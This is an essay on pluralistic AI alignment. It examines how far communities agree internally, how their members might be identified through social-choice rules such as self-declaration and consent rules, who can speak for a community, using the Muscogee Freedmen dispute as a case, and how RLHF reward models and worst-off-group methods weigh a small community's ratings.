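Comparing averages can make a community look more united than it is. *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines three collections of offensiveness ratings and finds that no single demographic trait explained more than 6.2% of the variation in how people rated the same text. Raters agreed 63–71% of the time overall, and belonging to the same demographic group raised that rate by at most 3.1 percentage points. The researchers did not limit the comparison to texts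 about the raters' own groups, so it probably understates how much membership matters for those texts.

Members of a community differ widely even on words aimed at them. For *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) asked Black, LGBTQIA+ and women raters about posts containing slurs that some members of their communities have reclaimed. The raters' agreement scores ranged from 0.06 to 0.21, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means complete agreement.

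Disability research shows disagreement within the community, with some pattern to it. For Microsoft's *DisaBench* (Kim, Tanase and Mallon, 2026), four evaluators with lived experience of disability judged 525 model responses. Two evaluators judged each response, and they disagreed on 27.2% of them. Agreement was highest about physical harm and stereotyping, but barely better than chance about pity. When rating the prompts, each evaluator gave the highest scores to the harms closest to their own disability.

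Phutane and Vashistha (2025), in *Disability Across Cultures*, recruited 130 disabled people in the United States and 45 in India to rate social media comments. The Indian participants rated ableist comments somewhat higher (6.97 out of 10, against 6.47), and the two groups' ratings were only moderately correlated. In their reasoning, Indian participants paid more attention to the speaker's intentions and often wanted to educate the speaker. Disabled people may therefore be too broad a group for a developer to consult as a single community.

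These findings undermine the idea that any one member can speak for the rest, but they are weaker evidence against the claim that members know more as a group. In the study by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, demographic information barely helped models predict one person's rating but clearly helped them predict averages, where individual quirks cancel out. Developers also need to know when members disagree. Fleisig and colleagues suggest that text which divides the targeted group may deserve especially careful attention. On pity, for instance, a developer would do better to record the disagreement than to pick one evaluator's answer.

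### Whether a model can stand in for members

A developer that wants only a community's average view might not have to ask many members. Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Fallback to Frontline*, used 120 online comments, each rated for toxicity by at least 50 members of the relevant gender group. Other people and several language models then guessed what percentage of the group would find each comment toxic. A single guess from a leading model was more accurate than one person's guess, even when that person belonged to the group. For women's views, the model's guess was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own ratings.

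The explanation is mostly statistical. One member reports her own view perfectly well, but her view may be far from the average. If a share p of the community would agree with a statement and a developer asks n members at random, the average of their answers has

expected squared error = p(1 − p) / n

Suppose 10% of the community in the panel example would agree with the rule about ceremonies. An estimate based on one member is then typically off by 30 percentage points, one based on four by 15, and one based on forty by just under 5. A model that was typically off by 15 points would do as well as four members but much worse than forty.

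Amin and colleagues also found that a model's errors grew as groups became smaller or more specific. People did better than most models at judging which comments non-binary people and men would see differently. Communities that claim authority over themselves are often small and poorly documented, so a model is likely to be a bad substitute for exactly the members whose views are hardest to collect.

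Models do worse when asked to speak as a member of a group. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) compared four models from 2023 with 3,200 human participants. Some participants answered questions as themselves, while others answered as they imagined a member of another group would. When asked what it is like to be a person with impaired vision in America, the models resembled the outsiders' imitations more than members' own answers in 18 of 24 comparisons. The same was true in 16 of 24 comparisons for non-binary people. When GPT-4 replied about immigration in the role of a person with impaired vision, it mentioned being unable to see images of crowds at the border.

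Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson trace this to the training text, in which a passage that mentions a group may well come from someone outside it. The models' answers also varied less than people's, because training rewards the most likely reply. In a hundred answers, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to cover only three of five possible positions. *Mind the Gaps* (2026) also describes reduced variation, in simulated "twins" of survey respondents. The twins came within about 12% of the best accuracy one could expect, but varied markedly less than the people they copied. *Distribution-First Population Simulation* (2026) cites a larger study in which twins varied less than humans on 154 of 164 outputs.

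On labelling toxic text, however, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson found no sign that models answered like outsiders. *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (Smith, Chilton and Bragg, 2026) suggests that community members may even like a model's work. Disabled participants saw notes on ableist language by GPT-4o and by trained members of the disability community. They agreed with both equally but preferred the model's notes for their consistency and accessible style, though they valued the emotional depth and cultural grounding of the human ones.

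### Táíwò's objection to deference

Táíwò accepts standpoint theory but objects to how people apply it. His essay begins with a freelance journalist, Helen, who offered to give him a story because she had no idea what it was like to be Black. Táíwò is Black, but he was a tenure-track professor and had not grown up in the kind of poor neighbourhood she had in mind. If he had, he writes, they probably wouldn't have been on the phone. The advantages that bring a member of a marginalised group into an influential room also make that person unlike most of the group. Deferring to whoever is present therefore tends to serve the group's most advantaged members, a pattern he calls elite capture.

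The people AI researchers consult may also be unrepresentative of their communities. Chance and colleagues deliberately recruited their raters through Black in AI, Queer in AI and Women in ML, networks of people who work in the field, and do not claim that the results generalise. More than 100 disabled people took part in the DisaBench workshops, but Kim and colleagues found them through an employee network, which leaves out disabled people who cannot get work. A developer that picks a community's spokespeople for convenience has little reason to think they are typical.

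Táíwò concedes that the person others defer to may still know more than anyone else in the room, and that deferring is often better than what people did before. A tenured Black professor may be a poor guide to life in a poor Black neighbourhood but still a better one than his white colleagues. Táíwò objects to deference as a default. He would rather people gathered information with those who are not in the room, as the residents and scientists did in Flint. A developer could do this by paying for random samples of community members and working with them to check disputed facts.

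### From knowledge to a right to decide

Better knowledge justifies extra weight on a question of fact. Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush showed in 1982 that if voters make independent errors on a yes-or-no question, the most accurate rule gives each person the weight ln(a / (1 − a)), where a is the person's chance of being right. Suppose the panel had voted on whether an AI would describe the community's ceremonies accurately, with 86.8% saying yes and the same split between members and outsiders. If members were right 90% of the time and outsiders 60%, each member would get about 5.4 times an outsider's weight, and the weighted yes vote would fall to 75%.

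To reverse the result, each member's answer would need a weight of more than 24, which the formula would justify only if outsiders were right no more than about 52% of the time. But outsiders who have all read the same bad encyclopedia article do not make independent errors, and 864 of them may provide little more evidence than one. A developer could then reasonably defer to the 36 members who say no, but only on the question of fact, and only if those members aren't all repeating a single source themselves.

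The rule in the panel example is about what the AI *should* do, and knowledge alone can't settle that. A doctor may know far more than her patient about an operation, but the patient decides whether to have it. Similarly, someone who knows exactly what a ceremony means may have no right to stop others from describing it. Turning expertise into power also raises a formal problem, since social choice theorists have proved that giving groups the final say on their own subjects can conflict with what everyone accepts.

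Communities have their own reason not to base their claim to authority on knowledge alone. If authority belonged to whoever best estimated members' views, a model that estimated them more accurately than a few members did would have a stronger claim than those members. Amin and colleagues reject that conclusion, noting that when the stakes are high, direct decisions by the people affected may matter more than statistical accuracy.

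Some researchers combine the argument from knowledge with one from harm. Fleisig and colleagues say that members of a targeted group are well suited to judge a text because they have relevant experience and are most affected by it. *Beyond Preference Aggregation*, a short workshop paper by Zhang and Lu, proposes tying "epistemic authority" to people's exposure to harm from AI. But harm is a separate ground for authority because it doesn't depend on what people know. The disabled contributors to DisaBench could exclude any category of harm they didn't recognise as meaningful, even if the researchers could easily measure it. Their experience explains why the researchers wanted their advice, but justifying the veto requires a further reason, such as the harm the contributors could suffer.

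## Who belongs to a community and who speaks for it

A developer can't give a community power without knowing who its members are, whatever the grounds for doing so. In the panel example, somebody had to decide that 40 of the 1,000 participants belonged to the community. The developer needs a membership list to triple the members' votes or respect their veto, though not to give every participant an equal vote.

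Survey researchers usually let people say which groups they belong to. In the survey behind *How candidates evoke identity and issues on TikTok* (2025), respondents picked their own groups in 12 categories, including religion, race and LGBTQ status, and then chose the three descriptions that mattered most to them. This method is easy to use, but many communities don't accept that a person belongs just because she says so.

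### Turning opinions into a membership list

Group identification, a small branch of social choice theory, studies this problem. The philosopher Asa Kasher and the economist Ariel Rubinstein started it with *On the Question "Who Is a J?"* (1997), where J stands for any identity. In their model, everyone in a society lists the people they consider members, including themselves if they think they belong. A rule then combines the lists into one official list. Kasher and Rubinstein propose five conditions for the rule.

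- **Consensus:** a person whom everybody lists is a member, and a person whom nobody lists is not.
- **Symmetry:** if two people's positions in the lists are interchangeable, both are members or neither is.
- **Monotonicity:** a member can't lose her place because one more person lists her, and a non-member can't gain one because one fewer person does.
- **Independence:** a person's result depends only on what people say about her and on which other people end up as members.
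- **The liberal principle:** if anyone lists himself, the official list can't be empty, and if anyone leaves himself off, it can't include everybody.

Only self-declaration, under which the members are exactly the people who claim to be, satisfies all five conditions. This is surprising because the liberal principle seems to rule out only two extreme results.

To prove this, suppose a rule excludes Ana, who lists herself. By monotonicity, she stays excluded if everyone else drops her from their lists. Say the official list is then Ben and Cleo. Now suppose instead that Ana, Ben and Cleo each list only themselves and the others list nobody. Consensus keeps the others off the official list. Ana, Ben and Cleo are interchangeable, so symmetry puts either all of them on it or none. The liberal principle requires at least one member, so all three are on it. But opinions about Ana are the same as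 before, and so is everyone else's membership, so independence requires her to stay excluded. This contradiction means that no such rule can exclude Ana, and the reverse argument covers people who say they don't belong.

Later work derived the self-declaration rule from weaker or different assumptions. Sung and Dimitrov (2005), in *On the Axiomatic Characterization of "Who Is a J?"*, showed that symmetry, independence and the liberal principle are enough. Fioravanti and Tohmé (2019), in *Alternative Axioms in Group Identification Problems*, replaced the liberal principle with a requirement that each person have the final say over somebody's membership, not necessarily their own. When there are more than two people, this requirement and symmetry together also rule out everything but self-declaration.

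None of this obliges a community to accept self-declaration. Kasher and Rubinstein call their analysis a purely logical exercise and invite anyone who dislikes the result to find which condition they reject. A nation with a citizenship law would probably reject the liberal principle. If three people on a panel wrongly claim to be citizens and the panel includes no actual citizens, the correct list of citizens is empty, which the liberal principle forbids. Kasher and Rubinstein suggest that fairness may require some self-determination in political groups but not in professional ones.

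### Consent rules

Other people's opinions count under the consent rules of Samet and Schmeidler (2003), in *Between liberalism and democracy*. A consent rule has two thresholds, s and t. A person who claims membership gets it if at least s people, including herself, say she belongs. A person who denies being a member stays off the list if at least t people, including himself, say he does not belong. In a society of n people, the thresholds must satisfy

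s + t ≤ n + 2

Boehmer, Bredereck and colleagues (2021) explain in *Fine-Grained View on Bribery for Group Identification* that without this condition, a person whose claim to membership fails could get in by denying membership. With five people and s = t = 4, the condition is broken because s + t is 8, which is more than 7. If someone with two supporters among the other four claims membership, she fails because only three people, including her, say yes. If she instead says she does not belong, only three people say no, which is too few to exclude her, so she becomes a member.

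The table applies self-declaration and a consent rule with s = 3 and t = 2 to five people.

| | Own answer | Others who say yes (of 4) | Self-declaration | Consent rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | Yes | 4 | Member | Member |
| Sam | Yes | 2 | Member | Member |
| Tara | Yes | 1 | Member | Not a member |
| Umar | No | 4 | Not a member | Member |
| Vera | No | 1 | Not a member | Not a member |

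Tara has one supporter but needs two. Umar says he does not belong, but nobody agrees with him, so the consent rule makes him a member against his will. Setting t to 1 would let him decline. The rule becomes self-declaration when s and t are both 1, and a simple majority vote among the five when both are 3.

A consent rule depends on people knowing one another. If all 1,000 panel participants judged everyone, the developer would collect a million opinions, most from people who had never met the person they were judging. The developer could ask only members for opinions, but it would first need to know who the members are.

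### Letting only members decide

A self-governing people may insist that only its own members can say who belongs to it. Taken literally, that is circular, because the developer would need the membership list to know whom to ask for it. Samet and Schmeidler (1998), in an early draft of their paper, try to avoid this circularity, using hobbits as their example. They propose that once a rule has identified the hobbits, changing what non-hobbits think about them should not change the result. They also propose that the people the rule identifies as hobbits should be the same people it identifies as entitled to define hobbits.

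Both proposals lead back to self-declaration when Samet and Schmeidler combine them with three standard conditions. A people's right to define itself then becomes only each person's right to define herself, which is not what most nations mean by self-determination. One of the conditions is a strict form of independence, under which whether a person counts as a member depends only on opinions about that person. Samet and Schmeidler accept that this condition doesn't suit rules that let only some people judge, and a nation that lets only its citizens admit new citizens has such a rule.

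Such a rule needs a starting list. Kasher had earlier proposed starting with the people whom everybody accepts, adding anyone whom a member accepts, and repeating until the list stops growing. *Procedural group identification* also analyses a version that starts with everyone who claims membership. With Kasher's starting list, one panel participant who accepts nobody would leave the community with no members. With either list, one careless member can admit a stranger, who can then admit his friends. Kasher and Rubinstein concede that it is hard to justify one starting list over another.

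Most communities decide who belongs by starting from an old list, such as a baptism register or a census roll. This avoids the circular problem of needing members to decide who the members are, but the community inherits any mistakes in the list, and the people who made it may have been outsiders.

### Four tests of membership

**Self-declaration** admits people who are lying or going by a family legend. It misses members who are afraid to identify themselves, and people who don't use the label, such as someone who loses her hearing at seventy and never thinks of herself as disabled. Answers can also change quickly. The number of people who reported being American Indian or Alaska Native, alone or with another race, rose from 5.2 million in the 2010 US census to 9.7 million in 2020. Much of the increase, which is too large for births to explain, came from changes in how the Census Bureau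 asked the question and coded the answers.

Descent is harder to fake where good records exist. But a descent test admits people whose only connection is a great-great-grandparent, and it leaves out converts and adopted children. It doesn't work for some communities. More than nine in ten deaf children have hearing parents, so it would miss most Deaf people.

**Recognition by existing members** can include an adopted child who grew up in the community, but it can also let a leader admit his friends and exclude his critics. Australian government agencies commonly combine recognition with descent and self-declaration to decide who is Aboriginal. Requiring all three keeps out more false claimants, but it also excludes anyone who fails any one of them, including people whom officials took from their families as children and whom nobody in their community now remembers.

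**Official enrolment** gives a developer a clear list of members, but only if the community has a body that keeps a roll. The roll can also leave out people with a strong claim to belong, as happened in the Muscogee (Creek) Nation in Oklahoma. Under an 1866 treaty with the United States, the nation abolished slavery and gave the people it had enslaved, known as Freedmen, and their descendants all the rights of native citizens. According to the Muscogee (Creek) Nation Supreme Court's *Citizenship Board of the Muscogee (Creek) Nation v. Grayson* (2025), three African Creek towns had seats in the legislature created in 1867. Around 1900, federal officials put the nation's people on two separate rolls, one for Creeks "by blood" and one for Freedmen. In 1979 the nation adopted a constitution that limited citizenship to people on the "by blood" roll and their descendants.

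Freedmen descendants can enrol in the Cherokee and Seminole Nations but not in the Chickasaw or Choctaw Nations, according to GAO, the US Congress's audit agency. A developer that relied on enrolment would therefore count some descendants as members and exclude others with similar family histories.

The test of membership a developer should use depends on why membership matters. If the community's claim is based on what members know, it makes sense to ask people who grew up there, whether or not they are enrolled. If it is based on self-government, the nation's citizenship law is the natural test. If it is based on harm, even self-declaration may be too narrow, because people are also harmed when others mistake them for members. Four days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, a gunman in Arizona murdered Balbir Singh Sodhi, a Sikh, because he took Sodhi's turban as a sign that he was Arab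 or Muslim.

Membership can also be a matter of degree. In *Fuzzy Group Identification Problems*, Fioravanti and Tohmé (2019) let people score one another's membership from 0 to 1. A developer could turn such scores into voting weights, but it is hard to see how someone could hold part of a veto.

### Who can speak for the members

An elected government has the best claim to speak for a nation because the nation's members chose it, can replace it, and have given it the power to sign agreements. But it doesn't necessarily control everything a developer might ask about. For example, Hopi ceremonies belong to clans and religious societies in particular villages, and some villages have long declined to send representatives to the Hopi Tribal Council. So the council's approval would not settle whether a model may explain one of those ceremonies.

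Many members of Native nations live far from their nation's government. *Governing Our Data on Our Own Terms* (Baysa, Lopez and Fred, 2026) describes the Tucson Indian Center, which has served Native people in the Arizona city since 1963 with health care, job training and emergency housing. For years the Center used its forms to collect data that answered other people's questions, and it now wants to govern that data itself. The Center is well placed to tell a developer what its clients need from a health chatbot, but it can't consent on behalf of their nations.

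A developer may be able to reach only a community's diaspora organisations. Uyghurs in Xinjiang can't form independent organisations, so groups in Munich and Washington speak for them. Exiles can criticise the Chinese government more freely than their relatives can, but they may know less about what people at home want now.

Advocacy organisations often speak for people who did not elect them. The grandparents of an autistic boy founded Autism Speaks in 2005, and for its first decade its mission included finding a cure. The Autistic Self Advocacy Network, which autistic people run, opposes the search for a cure. A developer that asked only one of them how a model should describe autism could get a very different answer than it would from the other. Being autistic gives the Network's leaders a stronger claim to speak for autistic people, but autistic people in general did not elect them, and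 some cannot communicate well enough to take part in either organisation.

A random sample of members avoids relying on self-appointed leaders and gives a better picture of how opinions vary. But the developer needs a membership list to draw the sample from, and the people selected have no authority to bind the rest. A panel of 40 members could tell a developer that most of their community probably opposes a rule about ceremonies, but couldn't negotiate an exception on the community's behalf. Where a community has a government, a developer could seek the government's consent and use a sample to find out whether the community's members agree.

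### The Muscogee dispute

The dispute over the Freedmen's descendants shows how hard it can be to identify a nation's position, even when the nation has a constitution, courts and elections. Rhonda Grayson and Jeffrey Kennedy, descendants of Freedmen, applied for Muscogee citizenship in 2019. The nation's citizenship board rejected them because they had no ancestor on the "by blood" roll. The nation's government argued that sovereignty allows tribes to decide who qualifies for citizenship (OPB, 2023), but a Muscogee district judge ruled for Grayson and Kennedy in 2023.

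In July 2025 the nation's Supreme Court upheld the ruling, holding that Muscogee law required the nation to keep the promise it made in 1866. The next month the principal chief, David Hill, blocked the board from issuing citizenship cards until leaders decided how to change the constitution. ABC News' *Black members of Oklahoma Native American tribe file federal lawsuit* (2026) reports that Grayson and Kennedy were still waiting a year after the judgment and sued Hill and the board in US federal court. Hill has asked the court to dismiss the case. According to Law360's *Muscogee Chief Says Court Can't Grant Freedmen Citizenship*, he argues that only a constitutional amendment and legislation can extend citizenship to the Freedmen's descendants.

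Suppose a developer wanted the nation's consent to a rule on how the developer's model describes Black Creek history. Hill heads the elected government, but the nation's highest court has ruled that the nation's citizenship board wrongly excluded some of the people with the most at stake. Grayson leads the Muscogee Creek Indian Freedmen Band, which speaks for many of those people but has no power to govern. One of her lawyers estimates that about 100,000 Black Creeks live in the United States, so enrolling even some of them could change who wins the nation's elections.

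A developer should not resolve this dispute, but it can't stay entirely neutral, because whomever it consults gains standing. The court's judgment is a good reason to include the Freedmen Band, and a better one than the developer's own opinion about citizenship. Because the judgment comes from the nation's own institutions, the developer can act on it and still respect self-government.

### Minorities inside the community

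Even undisputed members of a community may need protection from those who speak for them. Julia Martinez belonged to Santa Clara Pueblo in New Mexico and married a Navajo man. Under the Pueblo's rules, her children could not be members, although the children of men who married outsiders could. She sued the Pueblo, but in 1978 the US Supreme Court held that federal courts could not hear her case. The Pueblo's members voted to change the rules in 2012. Martinez could reasonably have wanted the Pueblo both to keep its authority and to stop excluding her children.

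Some liberals reply that members who dislike their community's rules can leave, and that those who stay have implicitly consented. In *Liberalism and Identity*, an outline of a research project, the philosopher David Enoch rejects this as an oversimplified view of consent. A person who leaves can lose her family, her home and the only place where people speak her language, so staying is weak evidence that she approves of the rules.

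Giving a community power over a model can also make dissent riskier. *Disenfranchisement in Spatial Voting Games* (2026) observes that if members decide what a group does, people who care about the decisions will also care about who the members are. It proves that some populations are unstable under every reasonable voting rule. In the panel example, leaders could disown the four members who support the rule and then report that the community opposes it unanimously. A recognition test likewise gives no voice to former members of strict religious groups, who know the community well and may have suffered in it.

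A developer can limit the damage by hearing from minorities within a community without the community's leaders present. It should also not treat a community's authority over its ceremonies as authority over what members say about their own lives. For example, a woman's published account of her forced marriage does not belong to her elders.

### False members

Suppose the developer lets a majority of the community's members on the panel decide the rule about ceremonies, and accepts anyone who claims to be a member. The 40 real members oppose the rule by 36 to 4. If 33 of the 864 outsiders who support the rule (fewer than 4%) falsely claim membership, it passes by 37 to 36.

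The same lie has little effect if the developer merely gives members triple weight. Overall agreement then rises only from 81.1% to 82.2%, because the 33 impostors are still a small part of the panel. A developer therefore has to check membership more carefully when it carries more power.

Careless answers can create false members even when nobody intends to deceive. When the Pew Research Center asked people in an opt-in online survey whether they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine, 12% of adults under 30 said yes. If 4% of the panel's 960 outsiders carelessly ticked the membership box, they would add about 38 false members, nearly as many as the real ones. Support for the rule among apparent members would rise from 10% to about 49%.

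Asking people to vouch for one another doesn't solve this. With s = 3, each false member needs two supporters, and the 33 impostors can support each other. Yang and Dimitrov (2016), in *How hard is it to control a group?*, study an organiser who tries to get certain people counted as members by changing whose opinions count. Self-declaration is immune to this because nobody else's opinion matters, but under consent rules with s of at least 2, the organiser can influence the result by adding friendly voters. Self-declaration still doesn't protect against people who lie about themselves. The developer needs supporters whose own membership is already established, for instance through a nation's roll, and should let people missing from the roll make their case in other ways.

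### A community that splits

A community can gain influence by splitting when a scheme counts groups instead of people. Suppose the developer averages the support in each group so that outsiders can't outvote the community. If 90% of outsiders and 10% of members support a rule, the average is 50%. The members then reorganise as four communities of ten, each with one supporter of the rule. The average of the five groups is now 26%, although nobody has changed their mind.

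Multiplying the groups' shares would exaggerate the effect, because the product would fall from 0.09 to 0.00009. One kind of public-input tool does multiply shares, but it uses an algorithm to find the groups by clustering votes, which at least prevents people from creating a group by announcing one. Giving each member extra weight removes the incentive to create groups altogether, because 40 triple votes count the same in one community or four.

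A split can also help the developer. If any recognised body can consent to explaining a ceremony, the four members who support the rule can form their own association and give permission. A developer that can choose which body to recognise will be tempted to choose that association.

Refusing to recognise any breakaway group would be unfair because some divisions are old and sincere. The United Keetoowah Band of Cherokee Indians and the Cherokee Nation are separate governments, and Law360's *DOI About-Face Stokes Yearslong Cherokee Land Rights Fight* describes years of litigation between them over land and health care. A developer could instead disregard bodies that form after it announces a vote. This would exclude the four communities of ten but not the Keetoowah Band, which Congress recognised in 1946.

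## How training on pooled ratings counts a small community

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard way to train on ratings, fits one reward model to all the raters' picks together, without regard to which community each rater belongs to. If 40 of 1,000 raters belong to one community, their picks make up 4% of the total.

Suppose the participants in the panel example, instead of voting on a rule, compare two responses to a user who asks about one of the community's ceremonies. One response explains the ceremony in full, and the other refers the user to the community. Everyone picks the response that matches their earlier vote, so 868 prefer the explanation and 132 prefer the referral.

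### Fitting the score

The reward model starts with more or less arbitrary scores. For each comparison, the training program computes a penalty:

penalty = ln(1 + e^−(score of chosen response − score of rejected response))

The penalty is large when the rejected response has the higher score, and the program adjusts the scores to minimize the total penalty. With a single pair of responses, the total is smallest when the probabilities given by the Bradley–Terry formula equal the shares of raters who chose each response. If a share p chose the explanation, its score is then ln(p / (1 − p)) above the referral's.

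For the whole panel, the gap is ln(0.868 / 0.132), or about 1.88. It would have been 2.20 if only the outsiders had taken part, and −2.20 if only the members had. Including the community therefore lowers the gap by about 0.3, but the explanation still scores higher.

The next stage further reduces the community's influence. In the ideal case, training multiplies the odds that the model will explain the ceremony by e^(β × gap), where β is larger when the developer lets the model move further from its starting point. If the model initially gave each response half the time and β were 3, it would end up referring about one user in 285 to the community, compared with one in 730 without the members' ratings.

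Halpern and colleagues note that developers of prominent systems also replace the raters' split on each pair of responses with the majority's choice before fitting a reward model. The model then learns from data in which everyone preferred the explanation, so the 132 objectors have no effect.

### Pooling as a Borda count

Developers usually compare more than two responses to a prompt, and the fitted scores then behave like a voting rule called the Borda count. A response's Borda score is the share of raters who prefer it to another response, averaged over all the other responses. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved that with unlimited data and a separate score for every response, the reward model ranks responses in the same order as their Borda scores. The proof uses the fact that in the best fit, each response's predicted average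 win rate equals its actual one, which is its Borda score. The predicted rate rises with the fitted score, so the two rankings must agree.

The mathematics is much older than language models. Halpern and colleagues trace its central equation to Ernst Zermelo in 1929 and credit a 2009 paper by Lowell Bruce Anderson and others with a version close to the modern theorem.

To see what a small community can and can't do under this rule, suppose the model has a third possible response, which gives only the account of the ceremony that the community has published. The panel ranks the three responses as follows.

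| Raters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 515 | Full explanation | Published account | Referral |
| 353 | Published account | Full explanation | Referral |
| 132 | Referral | Published account | Full explanation |

The full explanation wins with a Borda score of 69.15%, ahead of the published account at 67.65% and the referral at 13.2%. If the 36 objecting members lie about one comparison and claim to prefer the published account to the referral, the published account rises to 69.45% and wins. The members then get their second choice instead of their last. Voting theorists already knew that Borda's rule gives voters this incentive to misreport, and Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters have it too.

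The members' success is fragile. If the developer had happened to include a reworded copy of the full explanation, the explanation would again come out ahead, by 62.8% to 62.5%, because the published account would be compared with its strongest rival twice. Language models often produce near-duplicates. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to responses that closely resemble others, but the developer still has to decide what counts as close.

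### What the ratings leave out

A comparison records which response a rater prefers but not how much the choice matters to her. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US scheme for low-income students, so training teaches the chatbot to mention it less. Most users gain a little convenience, while some poorer students never learn about a grant that could help them pay for college.

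Members of the community may likewise care far more about the ceremony than outsiders do. If the developer could measure and average strength of preference, the referral would beat the explanation once each of the 36 objecting members cared more than 21 times as much as everyone else. But Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can reliably recover such averages from comparisons alone. Halpern and colleagues survey later work with more hopeful results. Under certain assumptions, two comparisons from each rater reveal much more than one, and the time a rater takes to choose can also indicate how strongly she feels.

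Better measurement of how strongly people feel would help a community that bases its claim on harm. It would matter less for a claim based on ownership, since an owner may refuse a request without feeling strongly about it. It would also reward people who exaggerate. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

Another problem is that a real reward model uses one function to score responses to all prompts, so it can't set each score separately. What it learns about car repairs affects how it scores answers about ceremonies. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that, for a simple class of reward models, this can lead the model to rank a response that every rater prefers below the alternative. Questions about a small community's ceremonies are rare in training data, so a general lesson that full explanations are good could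 outweigh the ratings on those questions, even if the whole panel had chosen the referral.

In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to simulate raters from two groups with different tastes, and tested how well a single reward model predicted each group's choices. When the groups were equal in size, the model predicted the second group's choices correctly 70.4% of the time. When the first group was ten times as large, accuracy for the second fell to 42%, worse than chance, while accuracy for the first rose from 66.8% to 71.6%. The imbalance in the panel example is larger still, with 24 outsiders for every member.

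Some newer methods don't fit a reward score. One of them, Nash learning from human feedback, trains the model so that no other policy's responses would be preferred to its own on average. According to Halpern and colleagues, it has the best possible worst-case guarantee for average welfare among methods that use only anonymous comparisons. But when one response beats every other by a majority, the method always gives that response. Here the full explanation beats the published account by 51.5% to 48.5% and the referral by far more, so the members would be no better off.

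### Weighting the groups

The simplest way to use group labels is to multiply each group's share of the total penalty by a chosen weight. Tripling members' weight lowers the score gap between explanation and referral from 1.88 to 1.46. When a member's weight is 24 times an outsider's, the gap is zero. At any higher weight, the referral scores higher, and under hard training the model would then give it almost every time.

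A developer can also choose whose ratings to collect. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) proposes a way to divide a limited labelling budget among groups to better capture each group's preferences. This helps when a developer has too few ratings to know what a community wants. In the panel example, the members' opposition is already clear, so more ratings would mainly confirm it. If the developer pooled the extra ratings without adjusting for their number, it would also give the community more weight by accident.

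### Training for the worst-off group

Chakraborty and colleagues' own remedy is to maximise the reward of whichever group is doing worst. Leaving aside the penalty for drift, the model should behave in the way that maximises

the minimum, over all groups, of the group's average reward

Their method first sorts raters who make similar choices into clusters and fits a reward model to each cluster. In every round of training, it finds the cluster with the lowest average reward and adjusts the language model to raise that reward.

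In one reported test, a model trained on a single reward from a 10-to-1 mix beat the original model 55.1% of the time by the larger group's standards and 45.1% by the smaller group's. Training for the worst-off group raised both figures, to 57.5% and 60%. However, the test used only 50 prompts, and GPT-4 was the judge. The groups' preferences were also at least partly compatible, unlike wanting a ceremony explained in full and wanting it withheld. In a smaller experiment, one group wanted positive film reviews and the other wanted short ones, and a review can easily be both.

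The clusters may not match the community either. On the single question about the ceremony, the method would group the 36 objecting members with the 96 outsiders who agree with them, and the other four members with the majority. The "worst-off group" would consist mostly of outsiders. A developer could use real membership instead, but would face the disputes over who belongs.

Small groups cause a further difficulty because a reward model fitted only to their ratings has little data to learn from. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) repeated the film-review experiment with smaller minorities and found that the worst-off method needed a minority of roughly 20% to bring the two groups near parity. Their alternative uses everyone's ratings to learn traits that all groups share, and each group's own ratings only to learn how much that group values each trait. It won up to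 20% more comparisons than the earlier method. It should work well for a minority that weighs shared traits differently, but probably less well for a community with a secrecy rule that few outsiders share, because few ratings from outside the community would help the model learn that trait.

### Where each group's reward starts from

The worst-off rule depends on how well off each group is compared with the others, which even perfect ratings data can't show. Comparisons reveal only the gap between two scores, so adding 10 to all of one group's scores would make that group look much better off than the others without changing any predicted choice. Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* that such a constant cancels out of every comparison in their own method, yet different constants can lead to different policies.

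In the panel example, the outsiders' scores are 2.2 higher for the explanation, and the members' scores are 2.2 higher for the referral. The table shows the result of applying the worst-off rule to these gaps under three choices of zero, again ignoring the penalty for drift.

| What counts as zero | Outsiders' reward (explain / refer) | Members' reward (explain / refer) | Resulting behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
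| The response each group likes less | 2.2 / 0 | 0 / 2.2 | Explains half the time |
| The referral, for both groups | 2.2 / 0 | −2.2 / 0 | Never explains |
| The explanation, for both groups | 0 / −2.2 | 0 / 2.2 | Always explains |

When the referral counts as zero, any chance of an explanation puts the members below zero and the outsiders above it. The members are then always the worst-off group, and the rule does best for them by never explaining, which gives 40 people out of 1,000 a complete block. When the explanation counts as zero, the outsiders get the block instead. Group size doesn't affect either result.

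Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, measure everyone's welfare relative to a coin flip between the two responses. When two groups are directly opposed, the worst-off rule then yields the coin flip, because any move away from it makes one group worse off. If welfare is measured from any other common starting point, including the model's behavior before training, the rule yields that starting point for the same reason.

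*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) uses a version of the rule without a reward model. It trains the language model directly on comparisons and lets the developer combine a weighted average of the groups' penalties with the worst-fitted group's penalty. The method scores each response by how much more likely training has made it, so the model before training serves as the starting point. If the developer counted only the worst-fitted group, the panel's ratings would leave the model unchanged.

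Choosing the starting point is therefore a large part of deciding who has authority. A community that owns its ceremony will set zero at the referral, because an outsider who is referred elsewhere loses nothing that was his. A user who believes that anything in print is open to everyone will set zero at the full explanation. The ratings can't determine which of them is right.

The scale of the rewards also matters, and a community can sometimes get fewer of the responses it prefers by becoming more united. Suppose 99% of members preferred the referral instead of 90%, which would widen the gap between their rewards for the two responses to 4.6. With each group's less-liked response set at zero, the rule would explain the ceremony 68% of the time instead of 50%. Each referral would add more to the members' reward, so the rule would give them fewer referrals to keep the two groups level.

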